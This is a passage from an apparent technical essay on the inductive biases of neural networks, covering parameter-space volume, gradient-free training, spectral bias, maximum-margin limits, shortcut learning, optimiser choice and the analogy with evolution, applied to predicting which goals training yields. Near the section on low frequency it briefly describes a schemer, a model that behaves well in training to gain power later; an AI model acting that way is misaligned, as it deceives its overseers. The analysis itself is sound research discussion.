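Mingard and colleagues explain both results by volume. If one function occupies vastly more of the parameter space than the others, a search that starts at random will probably find it first. They compare this to the "arrival of the frequent" in evolution. The explanation works only if the volumes differ enough to outweigh everything else that affects training, and noisy labels seem to shrink the differences.

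A factor of ten may be too coarse for predicting goals. It is small on a scale of 10³⁰, but the window goal in the kitchen example was initially only nine times as probable as the sink goal. An optimiser with a mild bias of its own could cancel that advantage without affecting the agreement found in these experiments.

### Training without gradients

A more direct test is to train networks without gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this with several gradient-free methods in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), and got test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples.

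Chiang and colleagues used the crudest of these methods, guess and check. They drew each parameter at random between −1 and 1, tested the network on the training images, and redrew all the parameters if it misclassified any image. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, to distinguish two classes of image. The training sets had 2 to 32 images. Larger sets quickly become impractical, since a random labelling of 32 images is right about once in four billion tries.

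The same network could fit its training images perfectly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, but random guessing did not produce solutions like that. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well take up much more of the parameter space than solutions that don't. However, they compared networks with the same loss, after adjusting for weight size. They acknowledge that SGD would have done much better without this matching, because it tends to reach lower losses. For larger training sets, they used searches that make random changes and keep the improvements. The results were again similar to SGD's, though such searches don't measure volume.

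Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the SGD networks in the comparison started with unusually large weights, spread between −1 and 1. A network with such weights gives very confident answers, so once it gets all the training images right, the loss is tiny and training almost stops. Guess and check does not have this problem, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which class it picks.

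Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard starting weights, accuracy rose to 96.3% for SGD and stayed about the same for guess and check.

How much SGD matters in these results depends on the baseline. Coin-flipping would score 50%. Choosing at random among networks that fit 16 images adds about 33 percentage points, and SGD adds another 13 or so. The architecture therefore accounts for most of the improvement over chance, but SGD removes nearly four fifths of the errors that remain. Much of the bias that people credit to gradient descent may come from the architecture, but this experiment does not support the claim that gradient descent adds almost nothing.

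Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Widening the layers improved the networks trained by SGD but left the randomly sampled ones mostly unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made both kinds worse, so they attribute that effect to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth always hurts. Chiang and colleagues had reported that wider networks also did better under guess and check, but Peleg and Hein argue that the earlier team's way of adjusting the loss is unsuitable for comparing networks of different widths.

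### Why random solutions can generalise

There is now a mathematical explanation of why guess and check works at all. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width *W* and depth *D*, with parameters chosen uniformly at random from all bounded settings that fit *n* training examples. They call this the "dumbest possible" learning rule. Suppose that a much smaller network, of width *w* and depth *d*, could have produced the data. They proved that, with high probability, the large random network errs on at most a fraction of new inputs that grows roughly as

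$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The proof works by counting the ways to embed the small network in the large one. A few neurons in each layer compute what the small network computes, and the others only have to avoid interfering, so many of their parameters can take almost any value. Each small solution therefore corresponds to an enormous volume of the large network's parameter space. A solution that memorises the examples constrains more of the parameters, so it occupies less volume. This argument closely resembles the explanation for symmetric shapes in the tile model, where repeating a quarter of the shape left most of the genome free to vary.

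For example, a network with *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10 has about ten million parameters, and older theory suggests it needs at least that many examples. If a network with *w* = 10 and *d* = 2 explains the data, the new formula gives 10 × 2 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000, or fifty times fewer. This is still far more than the 16 images in Peleg and Hein's test, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The bound also increases with *W*, so it gives no reason to expect the gains from width that SGD achieves.

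Madhow and Wang also allow for some wrong labels. The random network has to fit these too, but it can do so with narrow spikes around the mislabeled examples and remain accurate elsewhere.

### Guessing around a pretrained language model

Random parameters will never produce a working language model, but random changes to an existing model can improve it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a little random noise to every parameter of pretrained models ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The share of random changes that improved performance on a given task rose steadily with model size. In small models, such improvements were rare, and finding one required a structured search such as gradient descent.

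Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They test thousands of random changes to a model, keep the 50 versions that score best, and answer each question by a vote among them. On mathematics, coding, writing and chemistry, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods given the same amount of training computation. Part of the gain came from better-formatted answers, and some comparisons set a single answer from the standard methods against a vote among 50 models.

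These results suggest that the choice of optimiser matters less for learning a task once a large model has been pretrained, because many solutions lie near its pretrained weights. The prior then comes mainly from pretraining rather than the architecture. The nearby solutions also differ. Changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, so two models with the same score on the training task could behave quite differently elsewhere.

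### Weakening the bias

Most of the studies so far show that networks favour simple functions and also generalise well, but the first need not cause the second. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to change the bias and observe the effect. They replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function. Drawing the parameters from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions in deep tanh networks but barely affects it in ReLU networks.

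The experiment again used seven yes-or-no inputs, with each network trained on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested on the other 64. With narrowly spread parameters, the tanh network had almost the same prior as a ReLU network and learned simple functions well. With a spread eight times as wide, it did much worse on the same functions. It did badly on very complex functions with either spread. A learner with no bias, which picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half, did no better than chance on any function.

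The weakened network still had a strong preference for simplicity by ordinary standards. The researchers estimate that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. If there are about 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*, and each has a probability proportional to 2^(−*aK*), then their total probability is

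$$P(K)\propto 2^{K}\times 2^{-aK}=2^{(1-a)K}$$

If *a* = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely, which is roughly the result for the strongly biased network. If *a* = 0.9, a single function of complexity 100 is 2⁹⁰ times less probable than one of complexity 0, but all the functions of complexity 100 together are about a thousand times more probable than those of complexity 0. A small change in the strength of the bias can therefore determine whether a typical network is simple or complex.

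The experiment may be flawed because it changed more than the prior. Wider starting weights also change how SGD trains, as Peleg and Hein's results show. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the trained networks from the prior and the data alone, and the predictions followed the main trends for both the strong and the weak bias. They saw a similar loss of accuracy on MNIST and on photographs, though those networks were too large for them to calculate the predictions. They could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effects of too strong a bias toward simplicity.

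In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues sampled untrained networks with various designs to learn which parts of a network produce the bias. They found that the preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLU, and that networks made from other components can favour complex functions. Simplicity bias is therefore a property of the designs engineers use, not of neural networks in general.

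Their 2025 study replaced ReLU with activation functions learned for each dataset and found several kinds of task where the usual bias hurts performance. These included predicting quantities, learning from tables of data, and some cases of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that coincides with the right one during training, like the window in the kitchen example. On images, the best learned functions were nearly identical to the standard ones, which suggests that engineers had already found a suitable bias for images by trial and error.

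### Whether this is Occam's razor

Louis's group suggest that networks have a built-in version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, and that it works because the real world is full of simple patterns. They also see a resemblance to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every pattern a computer could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If the resemblance were deep, it might explain why networks generalise well on almost every task people try.

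Sterkenburg doubts this. His general critique of Solomonoff induction uses the 2025 journal version of the tanh study as an example, and he accepts that its finding is interesting and possibly significant. But the researchers measured a match between the prior of certain networks and one family of compression methods, which are sometimes a poor guide to Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but a Lempel-Ziv algorithm can barely compress them. A function built from those digits would count as simple under Solomonoff's method but as close to random when measured with a file compressor, and the experiments give no reason to think that a network would learn it easily.

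He also argues that simplicity isn't what makes Solomonoff's method reliable. The method eventually learns any computable pattern because it gives every such pattern some initial weight. The same predictors can be defined without mentioning short programs.

No real learning algorithm can have this kind of reliability. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, we can build a string by always adding the digit to which the program assigns the lower probability. The string is computable, but the program never does better than chance on it. Since this holds for every real learner, finding a network's bias "can only be a starting point". The next step is to work out which situations the bias suits.

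Mingard and colleagues would partly agree. They point out that their strongly biased, weakly biased and unbiased learners would all do equally badly when averaged over every possible function. The success of the usual bias therefore depends on what people ask networks to learn, and evidence from images and movie reviews does not show that this bias suits the choice between two goals.

### Double descent and large models

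Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) that inductive biases matter no less as models grow, contrary to the hope that a sufficiently capable model would simply find the right answer. His argument starts from double descent, a pattern in which a network's error on new data first falls as the network gets larger, then rises to a peak around the size at which the network can only just fit the training data, and then falls again.

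Beyond the peak, every network fits the training data perfectly, so fit can't explain why a larger network does better on new data than a smaller one. The larger network can represent everything the smaller one can, along with many more bad solutions. The improvement must therefore come from the kind of solution that training selects, and Hubinger concludes that inductive bias still matters a great deal in very large models.

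The argument shows that some bias contributes, but not which one. A larger network has a different parameter-function map, so the improvement might come from a better prior, from SGD, or from both. Peleg and Hein's results on width suggest that SGD is responsible, at least for small image networks. Wilson objects that double descent also appears in much simpler models, including linear ones. It is therefore not evidence of anything specific to neural networks.

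It is also unclear how far the argument applies to language models. In pretraining, they typically see most of their text only once or a few times and never fit it perfectly, so they may not be past the double descent peak. This weakens the evidence from double descent more than Hubinger's conclusion, because a larger model or a lower training loss would not have distinguished between the two kitchen robots.

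### From small functions to goals

The functions in these experiments are strings of 128 digits, or labels for 50 or 100 images. None of them describes a system that acts, and the method is hard to extend to goals in practice. A random network placed in a maze mostly moves aimlessly, so its behaviour is very weak evidence of what a competent agent would pursue. The relevant prior is the one among networks that earn high reward. Guess and check would have to find such networks by chance, and it is already impractical for a few dozen labelled images.

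The test inputs also limit what these experiments show. In the comparison of *P*<sub>B</sub> with *P*<sub>SGD</sub>, the 100 test images came from the same collection as the training images, and in the tanh experiment both halves came from the same 128 combinations. SGD could agree closely with random sampling on familiar inputs and still be biased towards different answers on unfamiliar ones, such as where to take the cup when the sink is no longer under the window.

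## Evidence from watching networks train

Random sampling shows which functions a network tends to compute before training. Researchers can also track a network during training to see what it learns early, late or never. These experiments include the effects of the optimiser, and many test the network on inputs unlike its training data.

### Why slowly varying patterns come first

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones. The linearised regime, a simplified model of training, explains why.

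Suppose a network has *n* training examples. Let **e** be the list of its *n* errors, each equal to the output minus the correct answer, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. One small step of gradient descent changes the errors to approximately

$$\mathbf{e}_{t+1}=\mathbf{e}_t-\eta K\mathbf{e}_t$$

Here η is the learning rate and *K*, the kernel, is an *n* × *n* table. The entry in row *i* and column *j* measures how much a step that corrects the output on example *j* also moves the output on example *i*. The linearised regime assumes that *K* stays constant during training, which is nearly true of extremely wide networks.

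For two similar inputs, *K* might have 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. If both outputs are too high by the same amount, correcting one also helps correct the other, and the errors shrink at a rate of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If one output is too high and the other is too low by the same amount, the corrections nearly cancel, and the errors shrink at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. An error that similar inputs share therefore shrinks 19 times as fast as one that changes sign between them.

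With more examples, the patterns of error that shrink without changing shape are the eigenvectors of *K*, and their rates are the eigenvalues λ<sub>*i*</sub>. Each step multiplies pattern *i* by 1 − ηλ<sub>*i*</sub>, so the fraction left after *t* steps is

$$(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\approx e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

With η = 0.1 and *t* = 100, a pattern with λ = 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original size, while one with λ = 0.01 shrinks only to about 0.90. The second pattern takes 10,000 steps to shrink as much as the first does in 100.

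In most standard networks, the large eigenvalues belong to slowly varying patterns, so the low-frequency parts of the error shrink faster. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias as this faster shrinkage. But the eigenvalues depend on the architecture. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) showed that two-layer networks cannot learn certain functions with odd frequencies if they lack the constants that engineers usually add inside each neuron. For example, such a network could learn a wave with four cycles around a circle but not one with three.

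The optimiser makes the error in each pattern shrink at a rate proportional to that pattern's eigenvalue. A method that divided each pattern's step by its eigenvalue would learn all the patterns at the same speed.

### The frequency experiments

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest and so accounted for a hundred times as much of the squared error. They used Adam on the whole data set at every step, so noise from random batches cannot explain the order.

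They also nudged the parameters of a trained network in random directions, which damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones. Fast waves apparently require precise parameter settings, so they occupy little of the parameter space. This is consistent with the bias present before training.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit, adding a wave to the correct answers as noise. The network learned the true answers before it fitted a rapidly varying wave, but it learned a slowly varying wave early and did worse on clean answers. Spectral bias therefore protects against misleading signals, including shortcuts, only when they vary faster than the true one.

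The linear picture is least accurate for the networks people use. Networks of ordinary width develop new internal features as they train, which changes *K* and can change which patterns are easy to learn. The derivation also assumes a squared-error loss, under which each pattern shrinks independently. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving a low probability to the correct answer. Under this loss, learning one pattern can slow down learning another.

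### The maximum-margin bias

Spectral bias concerns the order in which a network learns, but the optimiser can also determine which solution it reaches. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which it fits whenever *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from (0, 0), always moves in the direction (1, 2). It therefore ends at the point (1, 2), which is the solution closest to the start.

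Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a similar result for classification. Their model multiplies the inputs by a list of weights **w** and answers "positive" or "negative" according to the sign of the total. They assumed that some choice of weights classifies all the training data correctly, and used the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. This loss never reaches zero. It keeps falling as the weights grow, so training continues forever and only the direction of **w** affects the answers. Soudry and colleagues proved that

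$$\mathbf{w}(t)=\hat{\mathbf{w}}\log t+\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where **ŵ** is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. The remainder **ρ** stays bounded for almost all data sets, so the first term eventually determines the direction.

This happens because each example's influence on the weights falls exponentially with its distance from the boundary. Suppose one point has a margin of 1 per unit of weight and another has a margin of 2. When the weights have length 10, the nearer point has about 22,000 (*e*¹⁰) times as much influence. Only the nearest points then have much effect on the boundary, and they push it away from themselves.

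Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. The loss falls roughly as 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of training steps, but the distance from that direction falls only as 1/log *t*. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops about a thousandfold while the distance halves. A model's answers on new inputs can therefore keep changing long after it has classified every training example correctly.

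Momentum and random batches leave the limit unchanged, but other optimisers have different limits. For example, suppose the training data are (2, 1), labelled positive, and (−2, −1), labelled negative. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives the two features weights in the ratio 2:1. Coordinate descent, which changes only the most useful weight at each step, puts all its weight on the first feature. Adam rescales each weight's steps to a similar size, so its weights are roughly equal. All three methods classify the training data perfectly, but they disagree on new points. Coordinate descent classifies (1, −3) as positive, while gradient descent and Adam classify it as negative. Gradient descent and coordinate descent both classify (2, −3) as positive, while Adam classifies it as negative.

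Lyu and Li later extended the theorem to a broad class of deep networks, as *Position* (2026) recounts. They also found that margins in small image classifiers kept growing after the training error reached zero. For deep networks, however, the theorem concerns the margin relative to the size of the parameters. This relative margin can be large even if the network's boundary is close to the training images.

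### How one feature can block another

In cross-entropy training, each example pushes on the parameters in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. At the start of a two-class task, *p* is about 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised *p* to 0.999, the push is 500 times weaker, and the network may never learn a harder feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a case where common features slowed the learning of rare ones.

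*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated it with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, Adam, a different architecture and several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

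They also proved that, in the linearised regime, strengthening one of two coupled features reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. To counter this, they penalised large outputs instead of large weights. This stopped the network from becoming so confident in the easy feature that learning stalled, and it restored a curved boundary with a wide margin. Starvation can also be useful if the easy feature remains reliable after training, because ignoring the other features prevents the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

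Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied how strong the preference for simple features can be. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify the data using that feature alone. One of their data sets had 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The first feature needed one straight piece, while each of the other 49 needed four because the two classes alternated in five bands.

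The trained networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling the 49 complex features had no effect on their answers, while scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Without the simple feature, however, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples.

In a version with images, each picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained without the digits.

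Most surprisingly, networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature even when it predicted the label only 95% of the time and the complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks got about 95% accuracy on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covered them. In the Bayesian calculation for the kitchen robots, evidence against the window goal soon outweighed a large prior. Here the training data contained evidence against relying on the simple feature, but gradient descent did not make good use of it.

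Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and none fixed the problem, though they don't rule out that some version of SGD could. Their data sets are artificial, partly because "feature" is hard to define in ordinary images. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) responds to this difficulty with a rigorous definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Neither study shows how often deep networks ignore a better feature in natural data.

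### When more data changes which feature wins

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a rule for when a network abandons a simple feature. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of *N* examples, one could first describe a predictive model and then correct its mistakes. The best model minimises the total number of bits:

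$$\text{total}=L+N\times D$$

*L* is the cost of describing the model, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example needed because the model predicts imperfectly. A complex model overtakes a simple one at

$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}}-D_{\text{complex}}}$$

For example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. The intended rule becomes the better choice after 900 / 0.25 = 3,600 examples. As with regret in reinforcement learning, there is no switch if the two rules fit the training data equally well.

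Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that a network had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. Each image had a colour, which was easy to learn but predicted the label less reliably than the digit's shape. In some experiments, a column of pixels at the edge contained a watermark that also helped to predict the label, but only if the network memorised many arbitrary patterns.

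With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. When the watermarks were informative enough, the networks switched again, from shape to watermarks, with still more data. A network that relies on watermarks does better on images like those in training but can fail when the watermarks change. More data can therefore remove one shortcut and later introduce another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across settings.

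The researchers estimated *L* by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up the extra loss the networks incurred before learning it. A "simple" feature is therefore one that a network learns quickly, and the theory does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. It does predict the outcome when features compete, using measurements of each feature alone. But real networks changed more gradually than the theory implies, probably because they can use two features at once.

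This account seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks kept using a 95% reliable feature when perfect ones were available. Their training set may have been too small to reach the switching point, or gradient descent may have become stuck on a solution that an ideal compressor would have abandoned. Repeating the experiment with much more data would help settle this.

### Muon compared with SGD and Adam

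Muon is a recent optimiser that has become popular because it trains networks quickly. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines the drawbacks of this speed. The gradient for a table of weights consists of several independent directions, some much stronger than others. SGD moves furthest in the strong directions, while Muon moves about equally far in all of them. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, SGD moves a hundred times as far in the first.

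The consequences are clearest in a two-layer network without non-linear steps. If its starting weights are small, gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, each after a wait proportional to 1/*s*, where *s* is the component's strength. A simplified version of Muon learns all the components together and completes each in a time proportional to √*s*. With strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger component first, after a quarter of the weaker one's wait, whereas simplified Muon finishes the weaker one first, in half the time the stronger one takes. The linearised regime also fails to capture gradient descent's waits, because in that regime the error in every component starts shrinking immediately.

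To compare the optimisers on a task with a shortcut, the researchers added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the digit. They then tested the trained networks on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. Networks trained with SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape, while those trained with Muon relied mainly on the pixel. But when the researchers made the pixel brighter, it misled the SGD networks more than the Muon networks. SGD concentrates on whichever feature is stronger, so it learns a shortcut only when the shortcut is strong.

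The difference was larger in a task with seven input sources and seven output channels. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the correct response to a number was the same in every channel. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel. Networks trained with SGD also responded correctly on the untrained pairings, because they had learned one shared representation of the four numbers. Networks trained with simplified Muon fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the untrained ones.

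Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to count around a cycle of eight numbers. They trained it on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on a step of −2. The version trained with SGD did nearly as well on −2 as on 2, but the versions trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, did not generalise to −2.

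This last result is fragile. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched from squared error to cross-entropy, when they added layer normalisation (which keeps signals inside the network at a steady scale), and when they added the ordinary neural layers that transformers usually contain. Language models normally have all three, so the experiment does not show that SGD would make a language model behave better on new inputs. Still, it shows that two optimisers can fit the same data with the same architecture and produce different behaviour on new inputs.

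### Parity tasks in two architectures

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used only Adam and AdamW and compared architectures instead. The task was parity, which means classifying a string of *d* bits by whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. Changing any one of those bits reverses the answer, and knowing only some of them reveals nothing about it. Paren could make the task harder by lengthening the string, or add noise by flipping some of the labels.

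Transformers were more robust to unreliable labels than multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks of fully connected layers. MLPs tended to memorise the wrong labels but were better at learning long parities, especially with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

Unexpectedly, the transformers sometimes did worse with more data. With 18 bits and 10,000 training steps, accuracy on new strings was 75.7% with 8,000 training examples but only 50.1%, about the same as guessing, with 80,000. Accuracy on the training examples was also about 50%, so the larger set had not caused overfitting. When Paren allowed 100,000 steps for the 80,000 examples, the transformer learned the rule perfectly. The more varied data had slowed learning, and 10,000 steps were too few. Longer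 runs did not always compensate. At 22 bits, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000, even with ten times as many steps for the larger set.

Marty and colleagues' theory leaves out this delay because it describes the solution an ideal learner would choose, however long the search took. Extra data can lead an ideal learner to favour a complex rule while making that rule harder for a real network to find within a fixed number of steps.

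Paren also gave networks five simple features that were each right 60% of the time and one parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both MLPs and transformers generally failed to use the parity when it involved ten or more bits. Training on an unlimited supply of fresh examples helped the MLPs but often made the transformers worse.

### Which biases a developer can choose

The optimiser affects which kind of margin a classifier approaches and whether a network learns the components of a task in sequence or together. Developers can therefore change these biases by changing the optimiser, though in practice they have less choice than the small experiments suggest. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train very large models with SGD, because training becomes unstable. They got some of SGD's benefit from AdamW by switching on a small transformer's weights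 gradually, but success depended heavily on the learning rate.

Reliance on a single easy feature seems to depend less on the optimiser. It persisted when Pezeshki and colleagues switched to Adam and when Shah and colleagues tried other optimisers. Changing the loss helped in the crescent experiment, and removing the easy feature from the data worked in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Developers can likewise remove a shortcut they know about, but they discover many shortcuts only after a model has failed.

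Changing a model's architecture can also change its inductive biases. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted CLIP models, which match images with captions, and measured how strongly the models responded to gradual changes across an image compared with fine detail. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 in one model. Models that favored gradual changes more strongly did better on images unlike their training data but worse on images altered to fool them.

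### Why low frequency does not rank goals

As Pope complained, a ranking of functions by how fast they vary is not a ranking of goals, so spectral bias does not show that training favours goals that vary slowly with the input. Suppose one robot scores each place in a kitchen by how close it is to the sink, another uses the same scores with a minus sign, and each carries cups to the place with the highest score. The two scoring functions contain exactly the same frequencies, but the first robot takes the cups to the sink and the second takes them as far from it as possible.

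Frequency also depends on how the input is represented. Rahaman and colleagues placed training points along a flower-shaped curve and trained a network to fit a rapidly varying signal along it. The task became easier as the curve gained petals, because a function that changes slowly across the plane can change quickly along a winding curve. Similarly, a robot that learned the window more easily than the sink from camera images might learn the sink more easily from a map with the sink's coordinates.

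In trained image classifiers, whether the preference is for low or high frequencies depends on which inputs are examined. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found that changes to training that improved accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the images of each class. For text, the meaning of "frequency" depends on which sentences count as neighbours. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse the correct answer, and whether the two sentences are close neighbours depends on the features that the model has learned.

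Competent pursuit of a goal can also require rapidly varying behaviour. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can completely change the best reply, while a player who always makes the same kind of move follows a much smoother rule. A preference for smooth functions would favour that player over a competent one, whatever either was trying to achieve. This is also a problem for the argument that spectral bias makes training unlikely to produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for a goal of its own. The argument requires a measure of how quickly the schemer's behaviour varies in the features the model uses, and frequency in the raw input does not provide one.

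## How far the comparison with evolution holds

Evolution and gradient descent are both long searches made up of many small changes. Random sampling predicts much of what evolution finds among RNA shapes and much of what gradient descent finds when training small image classifiers. These similarities may tempt people to apply conclusions from one field to the other, including conclusions about the goals a trained system will have.

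| | Evolution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome | The parameters |
| What turns it into behaviour or form | Development | The architecture |
| What scores the result | Fitness | The loss |
| Where changes come from | Mutation, regardless of its effect | Calculation from the error |
| What the search carries forward | A population | Usually one network |

*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) draws the comparison differently, pairing the phenotype with the activity of a network's neurons instead of with its outputs.

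Johnston and colleagues cite the agreement between SGD and random sampling as a reason to expect the arrival of the frequent under many different fitness conditions. Mingard and colleagues reason in the other direction, using the arrival of the frequent to explain SGD. They prefer this analogy to a common one with physics, in which the search settles into an equilibrium, because reaching equilibrium could take far too long and they stopped training as soon as a network fitted the data. They also write that the evolutionary analogy needs further exploration. Louis belongs to both teams, so their endorsements are not independent.

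Evolution and gradient descent are both biased toward simple outputs, but this is weaker evidence that they are especially alike. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues list many other systems with the same bias, including models of financial markets. The bias comes from the way inputs map to outputs, so it doesn't show that mutation and gradient descent search in similar ways.

### Blind mutation and calculated steps

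A mutation occurs whether or not it helps, while a gradient step uses the error to work out how to change every parameter. But Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a blind search can follow the gradient on average. Their procedure adds a small random number to each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and measures the resulting change in the loss, Δ*U*. It keeps the altered network with probability

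$$\min\left(1,\;e^{-\beta\,\Delta U}\right)$$

The procedure therefore keeps every improvement, and is less likely to keep a harmful change the worse it is. The number β sets how strictly it rejects harmful changes. As the mutations become very small, the average path approaches that of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

Averaging obscures how little progress each random step makes. In a network with a million parameters, a random step typically moves only about a thousandth as far along the gradient as a gradient step of the same length, and it is as likely to go uphill as downhill. Real mutations can also have large effects. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes an experiment in which a change to the pathways controlling eye development gave fruit flies eye-like structures on their wings. The theorem doesn't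 cover jumps like that, and small gradient steps have no equivalent.

The formula for how long a rare form takes to appear in a population does not apply to supervised learning. Gradient descent can build a solution gradually if each step reduces the loss, so it doesn't need to find a finished one by chance. This is how it fits thousands of images, while guess and check fails beyond a few dozen. But many functions fit those images, and gradient descent could still favour the ones that occupy the most parameter space.

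Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* with up to 600 training images. Each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, so a network resembles a genome written in two letters. They estimated how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy by taking a random walk through the possible weight settings and steering it away from accuracy combinations it had already visited often.

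A typical network that fitted all 30 handwritten training digits classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 58.7% for networks trained by gradient descent. With 600 training digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also shrank for the other architectures and for pictures of clothing, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. However, gaps in accuracy tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Networks trained by gradient descent made 42% fewer errors than the typical network with 30 digits and 54% fewer with 600, so by this measure their advantage grew. For clothing, the reduction in errors fell from 40% to 28%.

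Gradient descent can also provably find solutions that random sampling misses. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, where the table has a simple pattern, as a multiplication table does. The paper proves that, for some kinds of network, widening the layers makes guess and check worse, until its answers are no better than those of a random network that ignores the data. Gradient descent still generalises well. Adding layers instead improves guess and check until it is perfect, at least in networks without non-linear steps. The width result does not cover ReLU networks, but it shows that good solutions can be very rare among those that fit the data and still be easy for gradient descent to reach.

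Reinforcement learning is closer to biological evolution. Training usually can't calculate the reward for an action the agent never tried, so the agent varies its actions partly at random, and training strengthens the ones that earned more than expected. The waiting-time formula therefore applies again. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of trying a behaviour in each episode, it needs about 690,000 episodes for an even chance of trying it at least once, however much reward the behaviour would earn.

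### Populations and single networks

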